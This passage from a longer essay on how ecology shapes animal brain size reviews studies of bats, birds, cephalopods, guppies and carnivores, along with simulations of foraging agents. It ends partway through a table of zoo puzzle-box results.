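Reproduction may also compete with the brain for energy. Butler (2005), in *Sex vs. Intelligence*, reports on a study of 334 bat species by Scott Pitnick's team at Syracuse University. Species with larger testes had smaller brains, and species with promiscuous females had relatively smaller brains than those with more faithful females. Where females mate with several males, a male that produces more sperm is likely to father more young, so energy spent on sperm may benefit him more than energy spent on the brain. The study only compares species, but it gives a reason not to attribute every small bat brain to flight.

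### Bats that migrate

Long journeys provide another way to examine the demands of flight. McGuire and Ratcliffe found that migratory bats had smaller brains for their body mass than bats that stay in one area all year, both in a direct comparison of species (p = 0.027) and after allowing for relatedness (p = 0.016). The migrants' neocortex was also smaller relative to the rest of the brain. The hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory in many animals, did not differ between the groups, and neither did two regions that mainly control movement and basic body functions.

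Migratory birds also have smaller brains than birds that stay put, and biologists have proposed two explanations. One is that a bird that stays through the winter has to find new kinds of food, which favours a larger and more flexible brain. The other is that the energy use and weight of a large brain make migration harder.

McGuire and Ratcliffe think bats help to separate the two explanations, flexibility and energy. Few non-migratory bats change their diet with the seasons as much as birds do, and many hibernate through the winter, so they should have less need for extra flexibility. That leaves energy as the better explanation for the difference in brain size. The inference is reasonable, but the study did not measure the bats' flexibility or energy use.

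The classification of species as migratory or non-migratory was also uncertain. Biologists rarely record that a bat does not migrate, so for some species the researchers relied on reports of breeding in the same place all year. In many species, only some individuals migrate. McGuire and Ratcliffe call their study preliminary and stress that it shows a correlation, not a cause.

### Hunting methods and learning

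If hunting among obstacles makes a larger brain more useful, bats that hunt this way might also learn better. Clarin and colleagues tested three closely related European bats. The long-fingered bat catches insects over water, where hunting is relatively simple because the smooth surface reflects most of the call away from the bat, so the main echo comes from the prey. The greater mouse-eared bat listens for insects rustling on the ground, and Geoffroy's bat uses echoes to find insects close to vegetation. Clarin and colleagues expected the long-fingered bat to learn more slowly and be less flexible, since its hunting grounds change little from night to night.

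The researchers had the bats crawl through a plastic maze so that no species could benefit from its usual way of hunting. Twenty-two wild-caught males first learned which of three boxes held mealworms they could reach. The researchers then moved the reward to the opposite box and counted how many attempts each bat made before it tried somewhere new. Finally, they added a second junction, where the bat had to turn in the opposite direction from before.

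All three species learned the first rule equally fast. The long-fingered bats took longer to try a new arm when the reward moved and were slower to learn the route with two turns. But once a bat had found the new location, the species did not differ in how quickly they learned to return to it. The way a species hunts seems to be related to some kinds of learning but not others.

Relatedness is unlikely to explain this result, because the two species that hunt in more complex places are less closely related to each other than either is to the long-fingered bat. But the experiment included only one species for each way of hunting, so some other difference between the species could be responsible. The experiment tested only behaviour, so it does not show that the better learners had larger brains.

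Zhong and colleagues compared the brains, wings and ecology of 145 species. Bats with more varied diets tended to have larger brains, and bats with higher wing loading (more weight per unit of wing area) tended to have smaller ones. High wing loading usually goes with fast flight, so this agrees with the pattern Safi and colleagues found. Zhong and colleagues think the energy demands of flight are the reason.

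But different parts of the brain followed different patterns. The hippocampus was larger in species with varied diets, and the neocortex was larger in bats that forage on the ground. The size of the regions that process sound depended mainly on body size. A single figure for whole-brain size combines these differences, although each may have its own cause.

### Small brains can handle difficult tasks

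The evidence from bats suggests that a demanding way of life can keep relative brain size low or fairly steady. It does not suggest that flight sets an upper limit on brain size, let alone on intelligence. Fruit-eating bats have larger brains for their body mass than other bats, and large parrots and crows can fly with forebrains rich in neurons. A bat's brain could therefore be near the best size for its way of life but well below the largest size possible in a flying animal.

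A small brain can also be very good at particular tasks. *Auditory opportunity and visual constraint enabled the evolution of echolocation in bats* compares Old World fruit bats, most of which do not echolocate, with bats that echolocate with calls made in the larynx. The fruit bats have smaller brain regions for processing sound, for their size. One of these regions, the inferior colliculus, weighed an estimated 13 mg in the common ancestor of bats, and the study found no difference between that estimate and its size in living bats. Estimates of ancestors from living species are unreliable, as the dispute over whole brains shows, but the inferior colliculus is also prominent in Maugoust and Orliac's fossils. Bats may therefore have had the brain structures for sophisticated echolocation for tens of millions of years, regardless of how the size of the whole brain changed.

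The Egyptian fruit bat has evolved another form of echolocation, in which it makes sounds with its tongue and can aim them without moving its head. UC Davis' *Bat Brains Organized for Echolocation and Flight* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated parts of the bat's sensory and motor cortex and watched which muscles moved. More than 40% of the area they stimulated produced tongue movements, a far larger share than in the primates and rodents that researchers have studied. In rhesus macaques, a large part of the cortex instead controls gripping.

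## Variable and complex environments

Bats that hunt among branches tend to have larger brains than bats that hunt in the open, so an animal's surroundings seem to affect how much it benefits from a larger brain. Surroundings can be difficult because they change over time or because they are complex, as woodland is. Most of the evidence about changing surroundings comes from birds, which live in nearly every climate.

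According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour helps animals survive change. When one food runs out, an animal that learns quickly can look for it elsewhere or switch to another. If the hypothesis is right, species in variable environments should have larger brains, and large brains should help animals live longer.

Variable environments often have lean seasons, and the expensive brain hypothesis suggests that food shortages should keep brains small. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) cites studies of frogs, marsupials and placental mammals in which animals in more seasonal habitats often have smaller brains. In the cost-benefit model, a hard winter can raise both the marginal benefit of intelligence and its marginal cost, so the model alone does not predict whether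 the optimal level of intelligence will rise or fall.

### Large brains and survival

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) found that bird species with larger brains for their body size had lower adult death rates, using data from 303 wild populations of 224 species. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found that such species also live longer, in a sample of 384 species. *Slowly but Surely* reports that the young of larger-brained primate species are more likely to survive, although they take longer to grow up.

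These correlations have another possible explanation. A bird that lives for decades has longer to use what it learns, so long life may itself favour large brains, whether or not they protect birds from change.

A more specific test is whether a large brain matters most where conditions vary most. *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero 2017) used yearly volunteer counts to measure how much the populations of 126 North American species rose and fell. Among small-brained species, numbers fluctuated more in more variable environments. Large-brained species had fairly steady numbers everywhere, as expected if their brains acted as a buffer. The result became borderline when the researchers allowed for the effects of crowding, which they could do for only 27 species.

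### Which came first?

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, tested whether large-brained birds live in more variable places. They estimated the brain volumes of 1,217 species by filling 4,744 museum skulls with lead shot. Satellite images gave them 15 years of data on how green each species' range was and how long snow lay there. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains for their body size.

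Most of the variation in brain size reflects body size. Environmental variation accounted for only 4% of it overall, but for 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls. The order that includes chickens, pheasants and grouse did not follow the pattern.

The link between variable environments and larger brains in birds could arise because these environments favour larger brains, or because large-brained birds are better at settling in them. Sayol and colleagues' reconstruction of bird evolution suggests that larger brains evolved after species moved into more seasonal regions, but they could not rule out the second explanation.

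Fristoe and colleagues found evidence for the second. They classified 1,288 non-migratory species as large-brained or small-brained, and as living in stable or variable environments, and estimated how often lineages had changed from one class to another. Large brains were generally as likely to evolve in stable environments as in variable ones. Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills, for example, all seem to have evolved large brains without living in especially variable climates. But large-brained lineages were more likely than small-brained ones to move into variable environments, or to remain where the climate became more variable.

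The two studies can both be partly right. Fristoe and colleagues sorted species into two classes, so their result misses any brain growth after a move that did not carry a lineage over the dividing line. Both studies also infer the past from living species, which can mislead, as the dispute over bats' ancestors shows. And food supply can vary even in a stable climate. Fristoe and colleagues point out that many parrots and hornbills must track trees that fruit at different times and places.

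### Two ways to survive a northern winter

A willow ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, weighs about as much as a cockatoo, but Harvard Gazette's *big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that its brain is only a quarter to a third as heavy as the cockatoo's. Yet grouse live all year in some of the harshest and least predictable climates on Earth.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, tested whether grouse are an exception. They used 2,062 species to estimate the expected brain size for a given body size, then compared relative brain sizes in 1,280 non-migratory species across six climate zones. In most of the world, relative brain sizes had a single peak at intermediate sizes. In the coldest and most variable regions, both large and small brains were more common than expected by chance, and intermediate ones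 were missing. The 623 migratory species showed no such split, which suggests that winter causes the split.

Large-brained birds that stay for the winter can find better food through flexible behaviour or memory. Some store food in autumn and retrieve it later. Small-brained birds that stay eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in snow but require a large gut to digest. A bird can hardly get enough energy to maintain both such a gut and a large brain. The small-brained species also have large bodies, which help them withstand cold and hunger, and they lay many eggs, so their numbers recover after a bad winter. Large-brained birds cannot recover this way because their young need long care.

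Birds with intermediate brains could do worse than birds with small or large ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a small-brained population loses 70% of its adults each year but raises enough young to add 80% of its adult numbers. A large-brained population loses only 30% and adds 40%, so both grow by 10% a year. A population with intermediate brains might lose 75%, because its birds aren't clever enough to find good food and can't live on needles, and add only 60%. It would shrink by 15% a year and soon disappear.

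One environment can therefore favor two very different levels of intelligence. Which one a lineage evolves probably depends on the body and habits it starts with. Fristoe and Botero think that the tropical ancestors of grouse already had small brains, large guts and large clutches, and that these traits happened to suit them to northern winters.

The statistical test for the split did not account for how closely the species are related, so small-brained birds may have adapted to such winters independently far fewer times than there are small-brained species. Even so, grouse show that a harsh, unpredictable climate does not always require a large brain.

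### Birds that leave for the winter

Migratory birds avoid the winter. *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds* (Sol, Garcia and colleagues, 2010) compared 600 species of perching birds, the group that includes sparrows, warblers and crows. Species that migrate further have smaller brains for their body size, as migratory bats do, but migration distance explains only about 7% of the variation in brain size that remains after allowing for body size. In the crow family, migrants and residents showed no clear difference.

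Reconstruction of the birds' evolutionary history suggests that large-brained lineages began to migrate and their brains then shrank, rather than that small-brained birds began to migrate because they could not cope with winter. If this is right, the birds' own behaviour changed the conditions they faced in a way that favoured smaller brains.

Migratory birds may have smaller brains than residents not only because long flights take energy, but also because what a migrant learns about one place stops being useful when it leaves. Some evidence suggests that migratory perching birds explore less and invent fewer new ways of feeding than residents. Sol, Garcia and colleagues found that resting metabolism and incubation time explained less than a third of the link between migration and brain size. Learning could explain some of the rest, but so could the energy used in flight, which the studies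 of bats did not rule out either.

### Where planning pays

The layout of a habitat can also affect how useful intelligence is. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) used simulated chases to find out where planning ahead helps prey escape.

In a simulation, a prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety while a predator hunted it. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It pursued the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. In some runs the prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 possible future states before each move, including the predator's responses, and using them to choose a direction. In others it followed a habit, picking a whole route that had led to safety before and sticking to it whatever the predator did.

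The first simulations used an empty grid, like open water, in which the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that could see further survived more often. But habit worked about as well as planning at every range, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and mostly kept to the edge of the grid.

In the second set, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked the view. The researchers generated 20 layouts at each of ten levels of clutter.

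| Clutter | Share of squares blocked (approximate) | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–5% | No clear difference |
| Medium | 8–15% | Prey that planned survived more often |
| High | 19–32% | No clear difference |

The prey had almost nowhere to hide when there were few obstacles, and few routes to choose from when there were many. With a moderate number, it could slip behind an obstacle or lure the predator one way and go another, and the best choice depended on where the predator was. Choosing well also required good sight. In the layouts with the most varied routes, planners that could see only a few squares ahead did no better than prey that had full sight and followed habits.

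Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps in their layouts with those in real habitats. The layouts that favoured planning resembled savanna, with patches of cover and open ground. Open water and flat seabeds were too empty to favour planning, and coral reefs were too cluttered. Animals can also see roughly a hundred times further in air than in water, so Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became much more useful when vertebrates moved onto land.

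The benefit of planning an escape would thus level off almost immediately for a fish in open water, as in the second worked case of the cost-benefit model.

The simulation may exaggerate how well habit works, since the habitual routes came from earlier runs in which the prey had planned. A real animal would have to discover them. The simulation may also exaggerate how well planning works, since planning used no energy and the prey had a perfect map and an accurate idea of how the predator behaved. But with 5,000 simulated states, the planner could look only about six moves ahead, because four directions give 4,096 possible sequences of that length. The shortest route to safety took 14 moves, which allows 268 million sequences. A planner that looked further ahead might beat habit even in an empty or crowded grid.

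Intelligence also has uses other than escaping predators, and some animals that live in water are good at solving problems. Mugan and MacIver mention that the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning are jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Both groups have unusually sharp sight.

### Cephalopods on the seafloor

Most cephalopods live alone and die after breeding once, so neither a rich social life nor a long lifespan explains their large brains. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) tested a mathematical model of how brains evolve in animals that learn mainly on their own. In the model, larger brains evolve where knowledge brings in enough extra food to fuel them. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and searched 3,933 papers for data on 79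 species.

The table shows how brain size differed with habitat and social life, in standard deviations, after allowing for body length and relatedness. For comparison, the effect of body length was about 0.75.

| Trait | Effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on or near the seafloor, not in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
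| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Lives in groups, not alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species that live near the seafloor, or in shallower water, tended to have larger brains. Species that live in groups did not, even when only squid and cuttlefish were compared. Large brains can evidently evolve without complex societies. But the study counted a species as social if it gathers in groups, and life in a school of squid may be much less demanding than life in a troop of monkeys.

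It is less clear why the seafloor would favour large brains. Shallow seafloors have more kinds of prey and hiding places than open water, but also more food. Variety would make a large brain more useful and plentiful food would make it easier to fuel, but the study cannot separate the two effects. Predators may also matter. *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* attributes the complex behaviour of cuttlefish and shallow-water octopuses to both the complexity of their habitat and the danger of being eaten. Basava and colleagues stress that their correlations do not show what caused large brains to evolve.

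### Simulated brains in changing worlds

In a simulation, researchers can change the environment while keeping everything else the same. Heesom-Green and colleagues evolved simple artificial neural networks that each controlled an agent looking for food on a grid. An item's colour showed whether it was food or poison, and in worlds with more than one season, the colours that meant food changed with the season. Agents could learn during their lives. The researchers evolved each population of 150 agents for 400 generations and ran every condition 20 times.

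In one version, all networks used the same amount of energy. In the other, energy use rose with network size, so a network twice the starting size needed one extra food item every 100 steps.

When network size did not affect energy use, the number of seasons made no clear difference to network size. When larger networks used more energy, those that evolved with four seasons ended up smaller than those with one or two. Networks that could grow without using more energy became larger but found no more food. Mutations in the simulation often added neurons and never directly deleted them, so these networks may have grown without any benefit from the extra size.

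The researchers conclude that frequent change reduced how much food the agents found, and that this limited the size of network they could support. The simulation does not quite show that, because agents could not starve, and a larger network used the same extra energy in every world. Under the cost-benefit model, a smaller optimal network in the world with four seasons would therefore mean that extra size brought in less extra food there. A real winter may also make a brain harder to fuel, but these agents did not face that problem.

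A second set of simulations, in *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026), addressed which came first. Some populations evolved in a four-season world from the start. Others spent their first generations in a one-season world and then moved to four seasons, either suddenly or in steps. Larger networks always used more energy.

Networks shrank after the move, but after 1,100 generations they were still larger in populations that had moved suddenly than in those that had evolved only in the four-season world. In populations that had moved in steps, networks were larger only if the seasons were unpredictable. Populations with a stable past also found more food than the rest in unpredictable worlds, but not in predictable ones.

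This agrees with Fristoe and colleagues' account of birds, in which large brains evolve first and then help birds cope with change. It shows that a link between large brains and variable places can arise even if variable places do not favour larger brains, but not that this happened in birds, whose lives are far more complicated. Network size barely rose in the stable world, so most of the difference arose because networks shrank less there. The measure of success counted food but not the energy the networks used, so the larger networks may not have been fitter overall.

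### Can animals escape the limits of their environment?

An environment can require intelligence and also limit how much of it is useful. Unpredictable winters seem to make a large brain more useful to birds that can find good food in them, while planning an escape probably helps a small fish little in open water. The environment also affects how hard a brain is to fuel. All of these effects change which level of intelligence is advantageous, but none sets an absolute limit on it.

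The effects of a variable environment also depend on what the animal does. A bird that stores food in autumn still faces winter, but it has more to eat. If a good memory lets it find those stores, its brain helps supply the energy it needs to run. Michael Muthukrishna, one of the cephalopod researchers, writes in Inference that brains adapt to the energy an animal could obtain "with the right behavioral innovation" as well as to what is already available. Such an innovation can raise the animal's optimal brain size over evolutionary time. This may have happened repeatedly in human ancestors, who changed their food supply with tools and cooking.

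Changing its way of life can also lower an animal's optimum. Migratory birds escaped the northern winter, and their brains appear to have shrunk.

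## How predators affect the brains of their prey

Predators can change both the benefits and the drawbacks of a larger brain for their prey. Prey that notice a hidden predator, remember where it waits or judge well when to flee are more likely to survive. But a large-brained animal needs extra food, and finding it exposes the animal to predators for longer. Its young also grow slowly, so predators may kill many of them before they breed.

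The effect of predators on the brain size of their prey depends largely on whether intelligence reduces the danger. Suppose that predators kill 60% of a population each year, and that adults breed once a year until they die. An animal that is ready to breed now can expect an average of 1.7 breeding seasons. If a larger brain delayed breeding by a year and did not improve survival, this would fall to 0.7. But if the larger brain also halved the yearly risk to 30%, the animal could expect 2.3 seasons despite the delay. The same predators could therefore favour smaller brains in one species and larger brains in another.

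### Guppies bred for brain size

The most direct evidence comes from guppies, small fish that live in the streams of Trinidad. In 2011, Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues in Sweden began breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers first let each pair produce at least two broods. They then compared the parents' brain weights with those expected for their body length, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the top and bottom fifth of pairs. They did this in three separate populations of 75 pairs, producing three large-brained and three small-brained lines, whereas the Polish experiment on mice had only one line of each kind.

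After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by about 9% in brain size. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020) reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. Adult body size had not changed.

To test learning, the team put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food beside the same number. They later showed the cards without food and noted which one each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but males showed no such difference.

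Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the result showed better cognition. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might have been hungrier. Large-brained fish might also have preferred four symbols from the start, or found the symbols easier to notice because the visual part of their brain was larger.

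In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that all the fish ate every day during the experiment, and that in a separate test of 24 females the large-brained ones were no keener to feed. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear difference in preference for either number. The visual region made up the same share of the brain in the large-brained and small-brained lines.

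The reply deals well with the idea that small-brained fish missed their training. It is weaker on vision, because a visual region that takes up the same share of a larger brain is larger too. Large-brained fish might therefore see the symbols better and choose correctly more often without being any better at learning.

Later tests make better learning more plausible. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was access to females. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues trained 96 females to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then swapped the correct colour ten times. Large- and small-brained females learned the first colour equally well, but the large-brained females learned the new colour faster after the swaps, so better eyesight is unlikely to explain the difference. The large-brained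 females also made more mistakes on the first trial after a swap, which suggests that they remembered the old colour better.

But both groups of guppies did worse as the swaps went on, whereas some animals gradually learn to switch as soon as a colour stops working. The larger brains improved learning and memory but did not give the fish a more efficient strategy.

### What the larger brains cost

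Besides having smaller guts, the large-brained lines produced about 15% fewer offspring, although National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains* puts the reduction at 19%. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept fish in individual tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The large-brained fish lived 18% less time than the small-brained fish, averaging 1,044 days compared with 1,274. The large-brained lines also grew more slowly when young and had weaker innate immune responses. They ate no more than the small-brained fish, so they seem to have met the brain's energy needs by using less energy elsewhere in the body.

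All these comparisons are between lines that the researchers bred in opposite directions, so they do not show how much of the difference in fertility comes from a loss in the large-brained fish and how much from a gain in the small-brained fish. Leslie Aiello, co-author of the expensive tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the conclusions beyond guppies because other species may support large brains in other ways.

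### A trial with a live predator

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues tested whether larger brains help guppies survive. They built six artificial streams and put 800 adults in each, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After about six weeks, they added one pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies, to each stream. They counted the survivors every week for 13 weeks. The table shows the estimated share still alive at the end.

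| | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

Large-brained females were 15% more likely to survive than small-brained females, but brain size made no clear difference in males. Large-brained males are also more colourful, and the researchers suggest that this may have made them easier for the cichlids to see, cancelling out any advantage in avoiding attack.

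Female guppies with larger brains may be better at judging danger. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which gives them information but can get them eaten. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, showed guppies a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid. Large-brained females made fewer and shorter inspections than small-brained females, perhaps because they needed less time to assess the threat. They probably weren't just more timid, since large-brained guppies tend to explore more. Again, brain size had no effect in males.

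Enlarging one part of the brain may also help prey avoid predators. In *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) tested fish from lines bred for a large or small telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which is important for learning. They released shoals of eight into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. Shoals with larger telencephalons took an average of 50 seconds to get most of their fish into the safe arm, compared with 75 seconds for the other shoals. Fish with larger telencephalons were no more likely to choose the safe arm first.

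Better survival does not necessarily mean higher fitness. If large-brained females are 15% more likely to survive but have 15% fewer offspring, a rough estimate of their relative fitness is 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98, so the two effects nearly cancel. Without predators, only the reduction in offspring would remain. The actual result would depend on when the fish breed and how long they face the predator.

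The streams also differed from the wild. The researchers provided plenty of food and never saw a cichlid attack at feeding time, so a fish that needed more energy did not have to take more risks to get it. In the wild, feeding a large brain might be more dangerous. But large-brained fish might also be better at finding food, which would make their advantage greater than it was in the experiment.

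### Conflicting evidence from wild fish

Waterfalls in Trinidad keep many predatory fish out of the upper parts of streams, so biologists can compare similar fish that face very different dangers. *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild* (Kotrschal, Deacon and colleagues, 2017) examined female guppies from 16 sites where biologists had counted the local fish and prawns 20 times over five years. Guppies had larger brains where there were more large prawns, which ambush them. Brain size was not clearly linked to the pike cichlid, the predator in the laboratory trial.

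Brain size was also unrelated to the number of fish species that might eat guppies. This does not fit Wooster, Whiting and colleagues' argument in *Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution* that more varied predators should favour more intelligent prey, because the prey have more kinds of danger to recognise and remember.

Predators can also change a fish's brain within its lifetime. *Male guppies grow larger brains in response to predator exposure* reports that males raised with signs of predators developed brains 21% heavier than those of other males, while females' brains did not change. This difference is larger than the one produced by five generations of selective breeding. If wild males from dangerous streams have larger brains, the cause may be their upbringing rather than their genes.

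The pattern is reversed in the Trinidadian killifish, which shares many streams with guppies. *Coordinated evolution of brain size, structure, and eye size in Trinidadian killifish* (Howell, Beston and colleagues, 2020) reports that males from sites without large predatory fish have evolved larger brains. One proposed explanation is that killifish become more crowded without these predators, and a larger brain helps them compete for food. Guppies eat young killifish, but *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences* (Beston, Broyles and Walsh, 2017) found no link between this threat and the brain size of adults. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* (Reyes, Bittar and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 guppy populations in Colombia and found that the relationship between predators and brain size differed between the sexes.

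Populations that live with different predators usually also differ in other ways, such as crowding and food supply. In *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by testing directly whether a predator removes fish with particular brains. They let a cichlid hunt groups of 180 guppies until 13–23% remained. For comparison, they kept other guppies in transparent tanks where they could see and smell the predator but it could not reach them. Males showed no difference. Among larger females, the survivors had relatively larger brains than the protected fish, but among smaller females they had relatively smaller ones, so a single predator may favour different relative brain sizes in prey of different body sizes.

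### Moving guppies away from predators

In 2008 and 2009, biologists moved guppies from one site in Trinidad where pike cichlids preyed on them to four streams without pike cichlids. In *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020) examined descendants of fish collected from these streams eight or nine years later, after roughly 15 generations. They expected smaller brains, because the guppies no longer needed to avoid the cichlids and faced more competition for food.

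| Stream | Relative brain size compared with the original population | Time to reach peak density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Lalaja | 12.5% larger | About 30 months |
| Lower Lalaja | 12.3% larger | About 30 months |
| Taylor | 6.3% larger (not statistically significant) | About 18 months |
| Caigul | 1.9% smaller (not statistically significant) | About 18 months |

The fish came from stocks kept in the laboratory for at least two generations, so the differences are probably inherited. If the absence of cichlids had a strong effect of its own, the four populations should have changed in similar ways. Mitchell and colleagues think food may be part of the explanation. The newcomers had plenty to eat until their populations filled the streams, and brains became largest where the population took longest to reach that point. They call this idea highly speculative, and four streams are too few to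 test it.

The experiment shows that brains do not always shrink when predators disappear, but it does not show that large brains are useless where predators are common. Testing that would require moving guppies in the opposite direction, or adding predators to streams that have none.

### Easy prey, armour and islands

Comparisons across mammals give more support to the idea that large brains help prey. *Predators prefer to hunt small-brained prey* (2006), a University of Liverpool news release, describes a study by Susanne Shultz which found that predators such as leopards, jaguars, pumas and chimpanzees took small-brained prey, such as small antelopes and mongooses, more often than larger-brained prey. This could be because large-brained animals are better at escaping, but they may also live in larger groups or in places that are harder for predators to reach.

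Primates that spend more time on the ground probably face more danger from predators. Dunbar found that when one of two related species spent more time on the ground, it also tended to have the larger relative brain size. But life on the ground also changes what a primate eats and how it moves, and Dunbar did not count how many animals predators killed.

If large brains help prey escape, animals with another good defence should benefit less from them. Theodore Stankowich and Ashly Romney found that mammals with defences such as armour or spines tend to have smaller brains. Wooster and colleagues take this as evidence that physical defences reduce the need for clever ways of avoiding predators. They expect the same of animals that rely on camouflage or speed. The link could also arise because some armoured mammals, including armadillos, have slow metabolisms, or because small-brained animals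 are worse at escaping and so more likely to evolve armour.

Prey on islands without large predators have much less need for any defence. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on Majorca and Menorca, had a small brain for its body. Food was also limited there, so a smaller brain may have helped mainly by saving energy. But brains do not always shrink on islands. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports relatively larger brains in the small foxes on islands off California, and concludes that the direction of change depends on the species.

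Different mental abilities can also have opposite effects on survival. In the Exeter study of pheasant chicks, those that unlearned quickly were less likely to survive. But Wooster and colleagues cite another study in which pheasants with better spatial memory were better at avoiding predators. They also mention that grey mouse lemurs, small primates that die mostly from predation, were more likely to survive in the wild if they scored higher across four kinds of mental task.

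### An arms race in brain size?

If cleverer prey favour cleverer predators, which in turn favour still cleverer prey, both could evolve larger brains. Harry Jerison saw signs of such an arms race in fossils, where hoofed mammals that had to contend with carnivores evolved larger brains than those that did not. Michio Kondoh later compared 623 pairs of predatory fish and their prey. According to van der Bijl and colleagues, Kondoh found that predators with relatively large brains tended to eat prey with relatively large brains, and that the prey's brains were relatively larger than the predators'. But two species that live in the same complicated habitat might both need large brains even if neither affected the other's brain size.

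Better fossils now allow a broader test. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, scanned 34 skulls and combined the results with earlier data. For about ten million years after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell. It rose only in the next epoch, the Eocene, mainly because the neocortex and a region that helps control eye movements grew.

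During the first ten million years, plant-eaters and mammals that ate at least some meat had similar relative brain sizes. Both groups evolved larger brains in the Eocene, and the meat-eaters overtook the plant-eaters. An arms race would produce growth in both groups, but so would broader competition for food and space, the explanation Bertrand and colleagues favour. Small-brained groups also died out, which raised the average without any change in the surviving lineages. Averages over millions of years cannot show whether particular prey evolved larger brains in response to particular predators.

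The first ten million years also count against the claim that predation always makes brains larger, because some mammals were already eating others then. Even where an arms race occurs, each side still has to fuel its brain and raise its young, so it need not continue indefinitely.

### When predators favour larger brains

Predators raise the optimal brain size when a slightly larger brain prevents enough deaths to outweigh its drawbacks. This is most likely when prey can learn to recognise danger, have time to act on what they notice, and can find enough food without taking many more risks. It is less likely when predators kill mostly at random or before the young can learn, or when running, hiding or growing armour works just as well with fewer drawbacks. The guppy results suggest that the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain can be nearly equal, and that the balance can differ between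 males and females of the same species.

Removing predators does not necessarily make prey more intelligent, because it also removes one reason to have a large brain. Some prey may evolve smaller brains, while others may keep or enlarge theirs because they still have to find food and compete with one another.

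## The cognition of apex predators

An apex predator's safety might leave it free to evolve greater intelligence, or might remove one of the reasons for having it.

The first view rests on the slow growth of large-brained young. If a larger brain delays breeding by three years and 40% of a population dies each year, only 22% of the young survive the delay, compared with 73% if 10% dies each year. Holekamp and Benson-Amram (2017), in *The evolution of intelligence in mammalian carnivores*, report Burkart and colleagues' argument that large brains can evolve only in species that grow slowly and survive well. This would exclude species that lose many members to predators they cannot avoid. Apex predators should then tend to be more intelligent than related species that other animals hunt.

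On the second view, a tiger gains nothing from being better at detecting or escaping hunters. Its intelligence should be only as high as hunting, breeding and competing with other tigers make worthwhile, and could be lower than that of related species with more enemies.

In the cost-benefit model, safety from predators lowers both the marginal cost and the marginal benefit of intelligence, so the optimal level could rise or fall. Apex predators can still starve, prey can injure them, and rivals can steal their food or kill their young.

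### Puzzle boxes in nine zoos

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the Carnivora, the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs, bears, hyenas and weasels. Between 2007 and 2009, Sarah Benson-Amram, Kay Holekamp and their colleagues tested 140 animals from 39 species in North American zoos. They put each animal's favourite food, from bamboo to dead baby goats, inside a steel mesh box. The animal could see and smell the food but had to slide a bolt to open the door and reach it. The researchers used a small and a large box to suit different species.

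Forty-nine animals from 23 species opened the box. In the table, a relative brain size above zero means that a family has larger brains than expected for its body mass.

| Family | Animals tested | Opened the box | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 13 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Raccoons and relatives | 13 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Weasels, otters and relatives | 17 | 47% | −0.01 |
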